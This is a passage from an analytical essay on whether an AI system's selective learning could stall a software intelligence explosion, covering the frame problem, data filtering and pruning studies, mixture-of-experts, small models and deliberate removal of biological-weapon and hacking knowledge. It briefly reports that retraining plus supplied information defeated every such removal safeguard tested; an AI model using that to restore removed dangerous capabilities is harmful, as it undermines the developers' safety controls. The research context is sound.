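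One critic objected that this skips the hard part of defining a measure that the AI can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel also argues that AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in other fields. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made small training runs 12 times as efficient, while better models made them 3.7 times as efficient. That supports Reed's low opinion of the record on algorithms. But according to Patel, most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which are jobs for a machine-learning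 researcher.

Patel's new evidence strongly suggests that the self-improvement loop can run, and it undermines his earlier doubt that a system which learns inefficiently could do original research. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because work in mathematics and coding is written down and comparatively easy to check. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. To argue that progress in these fields will extend to other work, he relies, like Davidson, on the generality of learning algorithms, which the new results in mathematics don't test.

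### Whether firms would hand over their data

Davidson guesses that, a year after a software intelligence explosion, AI will have learned to do most of the work in competitive industries. This assumes that the explosion produces an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, and current models are far less efficient. Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever close that gap. He thinks AI could also match human efficiency by learning from material it reads while working, by generating practice material from a little real data, or through an entirely new approach. He expects some combination to succeed.

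He is less sure that companies will share the data the AI needs. Many depend on private data to stay ahead of competitors, and AI suppliers currently win them as customers by promising never to train on it. An AI company could offer more than a firm's expected future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to one owner. But some chief executives would rather keep running their businesses, and others might hold out for a higher price.

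Davidson has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI learns from a firm's data and works only for that firm. The AI would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their data. These deals could also fail if the firm doesn't trust the AI company or if the firm's employees refuse to train their replacements. He expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, since a company would struggle to hold out once a rival had automated.

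That pressure is much weaker on courts, public hospitals and government departments, so the one-year guess leaves out much of the economy. Reed likewise thinks organisations with valuable data have far more power than they realise. He suggests AI companies might avoid the negotiation by entering industries themselves, one at a time.

### An observation that would separate the two sides

Davidson and Reed disagree about how much real-world experience an AI would need to learn a job that wasn't in its training, using a method its developers refined on digital tasks. On Davidson's view, it should need about as much as a person does, or less. On Reed's, it should still need many experts and a set of purpose-built practice environments for each job, however good it has become at AI research.

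Impressive feats won't settle this unless we also know how much data went into them. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If a robot needed a million hours of demonstrations to learn to fold laundry, that would be consistent with Reed's account, but if it learned in an afternoon, with a learning method developed on software, that would be strong evidence against it.

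Developers could test for this before any explosion. They could keep some occupations out of training and record how many hours of real work each new model needs to reach a professional standard in them. If that number fell steeply while the developers concentrated on coding and AI research, Davidson's argument would look much stronger. Current spending on expert-made training data is a poor substitute for this measurement, because even a company whose model learned very fast might find it cheaper to teach a common skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it on the job.

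## How selectivity could halt self-improvement

The best support for the claim that a selective system would stall comes from philosophers who asked how a mind decides what to ignore. They were writing about human thought and household robots, so their argument has to be reconstructed to apply to self-improvement. In the reconstructed version, a system can safely ignore something only if it already knows that the thing doesn't matter, but research sometimes shows that something matters when nobody expected it to.

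### The frame problem

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version of this difficulty in 1969, while trying to represent actions in formal logic. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has one rule for painting an object, which changes its colour, and another for moving it, which changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The two rules don't prove that it is still blue, because they leave open the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a rule that it doesn't. The number of extra rules needed is almost the number of actions times the number of properties, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties need nearly 100,000. Logicians have more or less solved this problem by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves everything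 else unchanged.

Philosophers then asked how a mind with a vast number of beliefs could know which ones to reconsider. Imagine a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. It must update its record of where the cup is, but it can leave the teapot's record alone. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot would never finish making the tea if it checked all its beliefs after every movement. Updating only the cup and the cupboard would be quick, but the robot might lose track of the spoon. Its designer can't just list what is relevant to moving a cup, because that depends on the task. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, what matters is that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

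Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, separates the problem of limiting what a system considers from the problem of making sure that what it considers is relevant. A system can easily solve the first without solving the second. For example, it could consider only the top three items on a grocery list, which would take very little computation but would almost always be useless. It could instead check every belief and discard the irrelevant ones, but that would require the computation it was trying to avoid.

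The same difficulty arises in training AI systems, which Chow doesn't discuss. A developer can easily remove nine-tenths of the subjects from a training set, but choosing which tenth to keep requires knowing something about the rest.

### Fodor's claim that anything may matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that nobody can settle in advance what is relevant. He argued that perception and language depend on modules, which he compared in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) to special-purpose computers that can consult only their own databases. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them, because the visual system can't use what the viewer now knows.

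This restriction helps modules work quickly and use few resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), people can repeat speech as they hear it with a lag of about a quarter of a second. Fodor thinks accepting the restriction to gain speed makes sense in perception, because an animal that reacts to a false alarm loses less than one that ignores a predator.

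Fodor thinks that reasoning, by contrast, combines information from subjects that seem unrelated. Anything a scientist knows may in principle bear on anything else, so "our botany constrains our astronomy" if we can find the connection. He calls this property isotropy. He also thinks a theory's plausibility depends partly on how well it fits with everything else a person believes, which a system limited to a fixed store of information can't judge. He writes that ignoring whatever isn't visible on the surface may work for a moment but is a poor policy in the long run.

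The encyclopedia's entry on modularity mentions distant connections in science between astronomy and archaeology, and between solar physics and evolutionary theory. Chow's example is that the motion of objects on Earth is relevant to the motion of the planets, though nobody knew how until Newton. An earlier astronomer who ignored falling objects to save time would have been following the best available judgement of what mattered.

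An AI system that studied only the subjects current theories of AI treat as relevant could likewise miss a new technique if the idea for it came from another subject. Fodor's claim is stronger than Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis because it implies that no subject is certain to be irrelevant.

It is also only a claim that any fact could turn out to matter to AI research, and the argument for a stall works only if many facts do. If very few ever matter, a selective system will seldom miss anything important. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor confuses everyday reasoning with what the whole scientific community has achieved over millennia. This is a good objection to Fodor's account of common sense, but it is weaker here because a self-improving system has to do science.

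Fodor also doubted that a computational theory could explain such wide-ranging thought. AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics by combining ideas from neighbouring fields, so computers can evidently do much of it. This doesn't refute isotropy, though, because these systems learned from an extremely wide range of text.

### Programs that improve by processing less

Eight years before Lenat blamed his programs' failure on too little knowledge, he co-wrote a paper on how programs could improve themselves by doing less work. In *Cognitive Economy*, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) assumed that storage was plentiful but computing time was scarce. They thought a program should track how people used it and redesign itself to suit. For instance, if a hospital simulator recorded only the order of events but most questions were about exact times, it might switch to a design that recorded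 those times.

They proposed two main ways to avoid unnecessary processing. The first was caching, or storing an answer for reuse. After Eurisko worked out that primes are numbers and numbers are objects, it stored the whole chain. One of its settings let it reuse a stored answer whenever recomputing it would take more than 200 milliseconds. The second was filtering out expected information so that the program could spend its time on surprises. People do this when they enter a room without checking that it has a ceiling.

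These methods make selectivity a means of self-improvement, but they depend on what the paper calls continuity, the assumption that a program's environment won't change too radically or too quickly. Unless the future resembles the past, past experience is a poor guide to what a program can skip. Lenat and colleagues don't consider an intelligence explosion, where this assumption would be hard to maintain. Each round of self-improvement could change the methods the next round uses, and a rule about what to ignore could go out of date faster as progress accelerated.

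The paper acknowledges two further drawbacks. Expectations make a program less likely to notice a surprise, because it tends to interpret new information as what it expected to find. Streamlined programs are also harder to change. Harpy, a speech-recognition system, was fast because its designers had compiled all its knowledge into one network, but any change to its grammar meant recompiling the network. Hearsay-II, a slower rival, avoided this by keeping its sources of knowledge separate. A self-improving system that made itself as efficient as possible at every step might therefore become harder to improve.

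A system might avoid stalling by reconsidering what it ignores, just as Eurisko could discard an old answer and work it out again. But each review uses some of the computation that selectivity saved, and a rapidly changing system would need to review its choices often.

### When ignorance pays

Even a system that understood all these risks would have to leave some things unlearned. A sensible agent stops gathering information when it expects more information to be worth less than the resources needed to get it, which economists call rational ignorance. The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* applies similar reasoning to intelligence. If finding the next improvement took more resources than the improvement was worth, a perfectly rational AI would stop improving itself and pursue its goals with the intelligence it had.

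The essay also argues that large advances depend on "unknown unknowns", which nobody can look for deliberately, and that being easily distracted may help people find them by chance. Some of its scepticism is out of date. It asks why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but AlphaZero later did. Its point about costs still holds, and an invented example shows when those costs would stall self-improvement.

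Suppose there are 1,000 fields, and studying each one takes one unit of effort. Ten of them contain an idea worth 50 units, but the system doesn't know which ten. Studying every field takes 1,000 units and yields 500, a net loss of 500. Now suppose a filter picks out 50 promising fields, which contain eight of the ten ideas. Studying only those takes 50 units and yields 400, a net gain of 350.

The system is also right to stop there. Two ideas remain in the other 950 fields, so studying one more at random brings an expected gain of

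(2 / 950) × 50 ≈ 0.11

at a cost of 1. As long as the ideas are useful separately, selection wins easily.

The result changes if the ideas are worthless separately but together produce an advance worth 5,000.

| What the system studies | Cost | Ideas found | Net gain if each idea is worth 50 | Net gain if only the full set is worth anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 fields | 1,000 | 10 | −500 | 4,000 |
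| 50 fields chosen by the filter | 50 | 8 | 350 | −50 |
| 50 fields chosen at random | 50 | 0.5 on average | −25 on average | −50, almost certainly |

The selective system now has eight useless ideas and no advance. If it considers one field at a time, it will stop, because it still needs two ideas and no single field can supply both. A system that looked further ahead would compare the 5,000 it could gain with the 950 needed to study everything that remained, and would continue.

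Rational ignorance therefore causes the stall only if the system is also short-sighted or unaware of what the missing ideas would make possible. Unawareness is the more realistic danger, since nobody before Newton could have estimated the value of connecting falling objects with planets. The advance also has to be valuable enough to justify studying every field. If the complete set were worth only 500, studying all 1,000 fields would still lose 500, and stopping would be the right choice.

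### How many ideas an advance needs

The example assumes that an advance needs all ten ideas and that nothing can replace any of them. Both assumptions matter a great deal. If a filter has an 80% chance of catching each necessary idea, and its misses are independent, then its chance of catching all k of them is

0.8ᵏ

If a filter has an independent 80% chance of finding each idea an advance needs, its chance of finding all of them is 80% for an advance that needs one idea, 51% for three and 11% for ten. A filter can therefore find most useful ideas and still rarely find every idea needed for an advance that combines many.

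Alternative routes reduce this problem. If twenty unrelated sets of ten ideas would each produce an equally good advance, the chance that the filter lets through all ten ideas in at least one set is about 90%. AI researchers have often reached similar performance with different designs, which gives some reason to expect alternatives. The stall argument is strongest for an advance that has many essential parts and no substitute.

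A system that learns all 1,000 fields still has to find the ten ideas that belong together, a disadvantage the example leaves out. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten fields from 1,000, compared with about 10 billion from 50. A sensible system wouldn't try these combinations blindly, but it would need some way to judge relevance. If it had a good one, it could probably have used it to choose what to study in the first place.

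### Ways around a missing idea

Science advances even though scientists' attention is severely limited. Chow concludes that people never solve the problem of knowing everything that is relevant, but get by on good-enough judgements, helped by how their knowledge is organised. Sotala adds in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that these judgements improve with experience. Novices reason carefully and still do badly because they don't know what to take into account, while experts often see it at once.

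Expertise depends on feedback. Sotala cites a comparison in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly despite their experience. Forecasters do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A filter that selects which fields a system studies gets similar feedback only about the fields it accepts, because the system doesn't study the others. The system could therefore become more confident in a filter that kept making the same mistake, unless it sometimes studied a field the filter had rejected.

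The success of science also owes a lot to numbers. Chow notes that science takes teams of people and long periods of work. Each scientist ignores most subjects, but they don't all ignore the same ones. In the example, suppose three systems each study 50 fields, and each has an independent 80% chance of catching any given idea. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance that they find all ten between them is

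(1 − 0.008)¹⁰ ≈ 92%

They do this with 150 units instead of 1,000. This is the best reply to the stall argument, but it depends on the systems making different mistakes and pooling what they learn. Three copies of one model with the same filter would use 150 units and still have only an 11% chance. A million copies of an AI company's best model could vary less in what they overlook than the people at a small university.

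A stuck system can also widen its search. If the two ideas it lacks are somewhere in the 950 fields it has not studied, it would have to study about 634 more on average to find both, for a total of 684. A system that studied fields in random order, without a filter, would need about 910 to find all ten. So even when the filter misses something essential, a selective system that later broadens its search would finish sooner on average.

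For this to work, the system must recognise that it is stuck and suspect the right cause. Recognising that it is stuck is fairly easy in AI research, because developers constantly measure their models. The cause is harder to identify, because progress would also slow if the easy ideas had run out or computing power was short. A project that accepted either explanation might refine its current approach instead of looking elsewhere.

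Finally, a system can store knowledge and look it up when needed. The philosopher Richard Samuels used this point against the claim that efficient thinking requires modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a mind can have access to everything in a database without reading it all. A search engine, for example, can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. The encyclopedia adds that the remaining difficulty is working out that bananas and mandolins are relevant in the first place.

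Chow compares this to searching a large bookcase. A reader looking for the Sherlock Holmes novels can find them quickly if the books are arranged by author or genre, but not if they are in random order. On this account, people look in roughly the right places because their memories are well organised, though Chow admits that nobody understands exactly how. Language models also learn many connections between subjects during pretraining, so a description of a problem can bring up useful material without the model having to search everything it knows. A model that never learned about a subject has fewer connections to it, even if it can read about the subject online.

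For this reason, leaving a subject out of training is riskier than leaving it out of a particular calculation. A model that has learned botany but doesn't use it on one problem can still use it on the next. Without that training, it would first need a reason to study botany.

### When a delay becomes a block

Selectivity would stop progress, rather than just slow it, only under a demanding combination of conditions. The next advance would have to need something the system had left out, with no other route to an equally good result. The system would also have to be unable to recover what was missing, or have no reason to try. And every other person or system it could turn to would have to lack it too.

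If even one of these conditions fails, selectivity delays self-improvement rather than halting it. Byrnes's imagined superintelligence, which never learned about cryptocurrency, could learn about it in a day because it knew what to study and could get the material. Present AI projects also have ready access to outside knowledge, since their models are trained on a wide range of text, their agents can search the internet, and their staff talk to other researchers.

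The conditions become easier to meet if each AI system chooses the training data for its successor. Suppose that every generation drops 5% of the subjects it inherited and never restores any. After 20 generations, only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the subjects remain. Each cut might look harmless, because the system making it would have found no use for what it removed. Later systems would then know less about what they were missing. This could happen even if the original data still existed, since a system has to suspect that old material is useful before it goes back to it.

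Keeping some breadth prevents a permanent block, but a very small amount may not help soon enough. Suppose the project in the example has found eight ideas and decides to spend 5% of its effort on fields that its filter rejected. It will eventually find the other two. But it needs to study about 634 of those fields, so it will have spent about

634 / 0.05 = 12,680

units of effort by then, nearly 14 times what a system that studied everything in random order would have needed. If the loop's remaining gains ran out before that, the delay would look the same as a stall to anyone watching.

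## What happens when models get less data or less computation

Developers already leave much out of their models, so some of the downsides of selectivity are measurable. They discard most of the web text they collect, build networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, and sometimes remove a whole subject for safety. Each choice saves a different resource and risks a different loss, so one could help a self-improving system while another hurts it.

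### Choosing better data

A model's error usually falls slowly as its training data grows. If P is the number of training examples, the relation is roughly

error = c / Pᵃ

where c and a are constants. This is a power law. For one large language model a was 0.095, so ten times as much text cut the error by only about a fifth. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that returns are this poor because many extra examples repeat what the model has already learned. A developer who knew which examples were redundant could discard them and get far more improvement from each one that remained.

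They worked out the theory for a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two groups by learning a boundary between them. They used a rough, briefly trained perceptron to rate examples near its boundary as hard and those far from it as easy. They discarded the easy ones and trained a new perceptron on the rest. When they kept the same fraction of every collection, the error fell exponentially for a while and then went back to a power law, but when they kept a smaller fraction as the collection grew, the error kept falling at least exponentially.

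This works only if data is plentiful, because a learner with few examples does better on the easy ones. The ranking also has to be accurate. When the rough perceptron's boundary was 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brought no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit rose to 46%. A learner can therefore safely skip less when its judgment of what is worth studying is less accurate.

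The gains in practice were smaller. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and only a few could discard a fifth of them without hurting performance. All the methods left some classes of object with too few examples, which the researchers had to correct. Pruning worked much better after broad training. In one experiment, a network that had already learned from a large, varied image collection could learn a smaller one from a tenth of its pictures.

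*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the most ambitious claim. It argues that methods which score examples fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, where the savings would be largest.

Language model developers filter much more harshly than that. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether such harsh filtering is necessary. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

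The unfiltered text went from giving the worst results to giving the best as computation increased. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did so after long enough training.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk text to the training data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. Web pages with their words in random order even helped, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still shows that "France" and "Paris" go together. The researchers argue that a large network, unlike a small one, has room to handle bad text in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest.

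On this evidence, strict filtering helps mainly when computation is limited. For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text selected by one standard filter only at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the size of the leading training runs they cite. They extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the figure is rough. But a software intelligence explosion would have a nearly fixed supply of chips, so its training runs would probably stay below that level. Choosing text carefully should therefore make the explosion faster.

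The experiment is only weak evidence that broad knowledge is needed. The filters removed foreign-language, repetitive and poorly written pages, but none filtered by subject, such as chemistry or history. The models also had to predict text, which is much easier than doing research.

False statements are a different problem from junk. A model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it read that claim often enough. In the four subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one, but their archive ended before 2023 and contained little AI-generated text. If models' mistakes accumulated in their successors' training data, as Byrnes expects, filtering out those mistakes would matter at any scale.

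### Making up for missing data

Computation can partly replace data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. Repeating the text too often or making the network too large raised the error, because the models began to memorise the text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values, up to about 30 times the usual one, prevented this. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better than training one very large network.

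They project that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques. In a test on mathematical text, several networks trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion. These savings are useful but far smaller than the gap between models and people, which the estimate quoted earlier put at a thousandfold or more. The projected fivefold saving also assumes unlimited computation, which a loop with a fixed stock of chips would not have.

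Another way to make up for scarce text is to train a model on artificial data first. Earlier researchers reported that this could lower a standard measure of prediction error by up to 8.6%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that it can help when natural text is scarce and the extra computation is not counted. Mixing the same artificial data evenly throughout training did not significantly improve predictions of natural text.

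### Data quality as a source of progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. It calls the tenfold rate odd because that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs aren't very different.

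Better data could account for much of the difference. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that the effect of recent changes to model design "is utterly dwarfed by 'better' data". Patel and Han's results support this for small models, with a twelvefold saving from data and a 3.7-fold saving from model design. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

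The two savings overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, but the recipe and data together improved only about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025, or 1.57 times a year. Forecasts that multiply separate estimates of progress could easily be too high.

One of their results counts directly against breadth. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that added medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. Patel and Han suspect that knowledge of patents and court opinions helps little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect the Pile to give better results in larger training runs, because the older collection is so small. A large model also has more capacity than a small one to learn subjects that may never come up in a test without neglecting those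 that do.

Gains from data were smaller in other comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the creators of the newest one claimed a tenfold gain. Epoch AI thinks that better data and larger training runs both matter, but that neither fully explains the measured progress.

If data has driven much of the progress, the consequences for self-improvement are mixed. AI researchers could test filters faster, as Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han, but the gains from choosing the best part of a fixed archive run out. Once a self-improvement loop had selected the best data on the web, it would have to create better data itself, and would eventually reach Davidson's human-quality ceiling.

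### Using part of the network or part of the input

Developers can also keep all the data and save on processing. Training a language model takes roughly

6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the sub-networks that the router selects. By this rule, the 801 model's training took about 2 × 10²³ operations, a tenth of what a network of the same size would need if it used every parameter on every token.

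The actual saving in computation is less than tenfold, because a network that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time doesn't perform as well as one that uses them all. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published studies that a mixture of experts needs about half as much computation to reach the same performance as a network that uses all its parameters. They treat this saving as constant, so it would reduce the computation needed for every later generation of a self-improving system by the same factor, but it wouldn't make each step faster than the one before.

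*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters. All of those parameters take up memory whether or not the router uses them, so the design saves computation but not memory.

Sparse attention applies the same idea to the input. In ordinary attention, a Transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A document of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons. If the model compared each token with only 2,000 others, it would need two billion, or 250 times fewer. The saving in total computation would be smaller, because attention is only part of the work and selecting the tokens also takes computation. A poor selection can also make the model miss a crucial sentence that is in the input.

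Patel and Han think such designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs practical, which would otherwise have run out of memory and time. If they are right, selectivity within the network has helped models become broader, because developers used the memory and time they saved to train bigger models on more text.

### Small models and the cognitive core

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed leaving most facts out of the network. His "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters, keep the ability to reason and use tools, and look up the facts it needed. If this worked for AI research, premise 1 of the selectivity argument could be true of the knowledge a system looks up without being true of the knowledge it has to store.

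Two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 show how differently size affects reasoning and memory. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has more than five times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's model card, both solved about 98% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition when they could run code. Without web access, the larger model answered about 17% of short factual questions correctly and the smaller about 7%.

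Small models can still store a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, although both took about the same computation to train. GPT-3 is much larger, with 175 billion parameters, so better training evidently made up for gpt-oss-20b's smaller size, at least on exam questions about widely taught subjects.

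Much of the ability of small models comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. Kim and colleagues distilled eight networks into one an eighth of their combined size, and it kept 83% of the improvement gained by averaging the eight. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation from ever better large models.

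A cognitive core made this way would still depend on breadth, because someone would first have to train the broad teacher. An AI company could use a large model to produce a small one, then run many copies of the small one as researchers. That would save a lot of computation in every round of experiments but little in training the next teacher. Kim and colleagues found a partial exception, in which a network improved by teaching a fresh copy of the same size, without a larger teacher.

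Looking things up isn't free either. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a core with 3 billion parameters reads a 10,000-token paper before answering a question. That takes

2 × 3 billion × 10,000 = 6 × 10¹³

operations. A model a hundred times larger could write a 100-token answer from memory for the same amount. The small model is far cheaper for questions that need reasoning and few facts. For work that constantly draws on a large literature, much of the advantage disappears, unless the system can store what it has read in a form that is cheap to reuse.

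Reasoning and facts are also hard to separate in research. The knowledge that a falling error curve may hide a data problem is partly factual and partly a habit of thought, so a developer couldn't easily decide whether to leave it out. The mathematics scores show that small models can solve well-defined problems, but they aren't evidence that a small core could choose good problems.

### Whether small experiments are enough

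Training that takes less computation should let a self-improving system run more experiments on the same chips, but it could already run a very large number of small ones. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study used 10¹⁹ operations. A leading pretraining run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the figure Mohri and colleagues cite, which is enough for 50 million runs of that size. Running more small experiments would therefore help only as far as their results hold for large models.

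Some results from small models hold at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer and found that this reduced efficiency by nearly the same factor at every size they tested, up to 29 million parameters. An AI researcher could find improvements like these using a few chips. However, small trials can mislead when they test one change at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

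The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, by contrast, grows with scale. Epoch AI reports that in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an early Transformer would need 352 times less at the larger scale typical of 2023 training runs. The exact number is doubtful because those runs are several orders of magnitude larger than the experiments.

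Small tests can rank options in the wrong order. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, unfiltered text gave the best models once there was enough computation, but an AI researcher with little computation would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. Researchers who tested such algorithms only on small models would reject them.

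A better algorithm may also bring little benefit until it is used in a larger training run. Standard models of AI progress multiply the quality of algorithms by training computation, so doubling either one doubles effective capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, automated researchers could discover a much better algorithm and gain little from it until they had more chips. Designs that need less computation ease this limit by letting a company do more with the chips it has, but they don't remove it.

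### Removing a subject on purpose

Filtering for quality usually leaves every subject in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one is missing. They tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and modify, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list terms that suggest such knowledge. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more precise version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

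The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed material but matched the unfiltered model on general tests. They also substantially resisted relearning the material when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Those results contradict the simple version of the case for breadth, that every subject noticeably supports the others. A model of this size could lose a substantial block of biology without doing worse on ordinary tests of unrelated subjects. The tests would not have detected the rare, distant connections Fodor had in mind, because those matter in difficult research and almost never in a multiple-choice exam.

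When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the relevant information, as a search tool would, the models could use it. Combining retraining with supplied information defeated every safeguard they tried. Their longest retraining used only about a two-thousandth as much data as the original training. A company that regretted leaving a subject out could retrain for much longer or start again with the full collection.

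Removal is harder when a subject overlaps with others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 521 million parameters. More aggressive filtering suppressed the unwanted ability more thoroughly but also damaged abilities the researchers wanted to keep. Sufficiently large models could learn those abilities from the remaining text. Larger models therefore reduce the side effects of filtering, but they require more computation.

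Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much of an ability can come from training on other things. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing its weights.

| Model | Score on a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
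| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

The removal erased 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the improvement in hacking probably came from the model getting better at programming, investigating systems and carrying out long plans. It also stayed strong at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

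Two differences help reconcile Moonshot's result with O'Brien's. First, K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it had presumably learned about computer security during K3's pretraining, and Moonshot mainly removed later practice. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning. Second, hacking consists largely of skills that programmers use every day, whereas much of the removed biology consisted of findings from particular laboratory experiments. A model can rebuild a skill from related skills, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment that could have gone either way.

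### If the missing subject were AI research

None of these experiments removed knowledge of AI research, which overlaps heavily with programming, statistics and mathematics. But they suggest that a strict filter for it would damage those subjects too, and that a gentle one would leave enough for a strong model to rebuild much of the skill, as K3.1 Pro did with hacking. Accidental gaps in a model's knowledge of AI research would therefore probably delay a self-improvement loop only briefly. Removing the subject would be an unreliable way to prevent an explosion, especially if the model could search the internet.

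The harm from a gap would depend far more on what was missing than on how much. Thousands of papers on minor variations could disappear with little effect. But if a company lost the idea of the Transformer and went back to LSTMs, it would need hundreds of times as much computation to train a model as good as those of 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation.

An AI system that could read the original paper would recover the idea almost at once. Without the paper, it could still test its guesses on the machines it already had, an advantage that a biologist lacks. The Transformer's sixfold saving was visible at 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in a few seconds. Recognising the right design would therefore take little computation, and nearly all the delay would come from thinking of it.

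## What growth models say when knowledge is scarce

A gap in an AI system's knowledge can delay one improvement or all of them. Researchers use growth models from economics to work out whether progress would still speed up despite such a gap. The standard model has no term for how many subjects an AI knows about, so knowledge enters the model indirectly, either by affecting how hard the next improvement is to find or as an input that can run short.

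### Why progress accelerates when r is above 1

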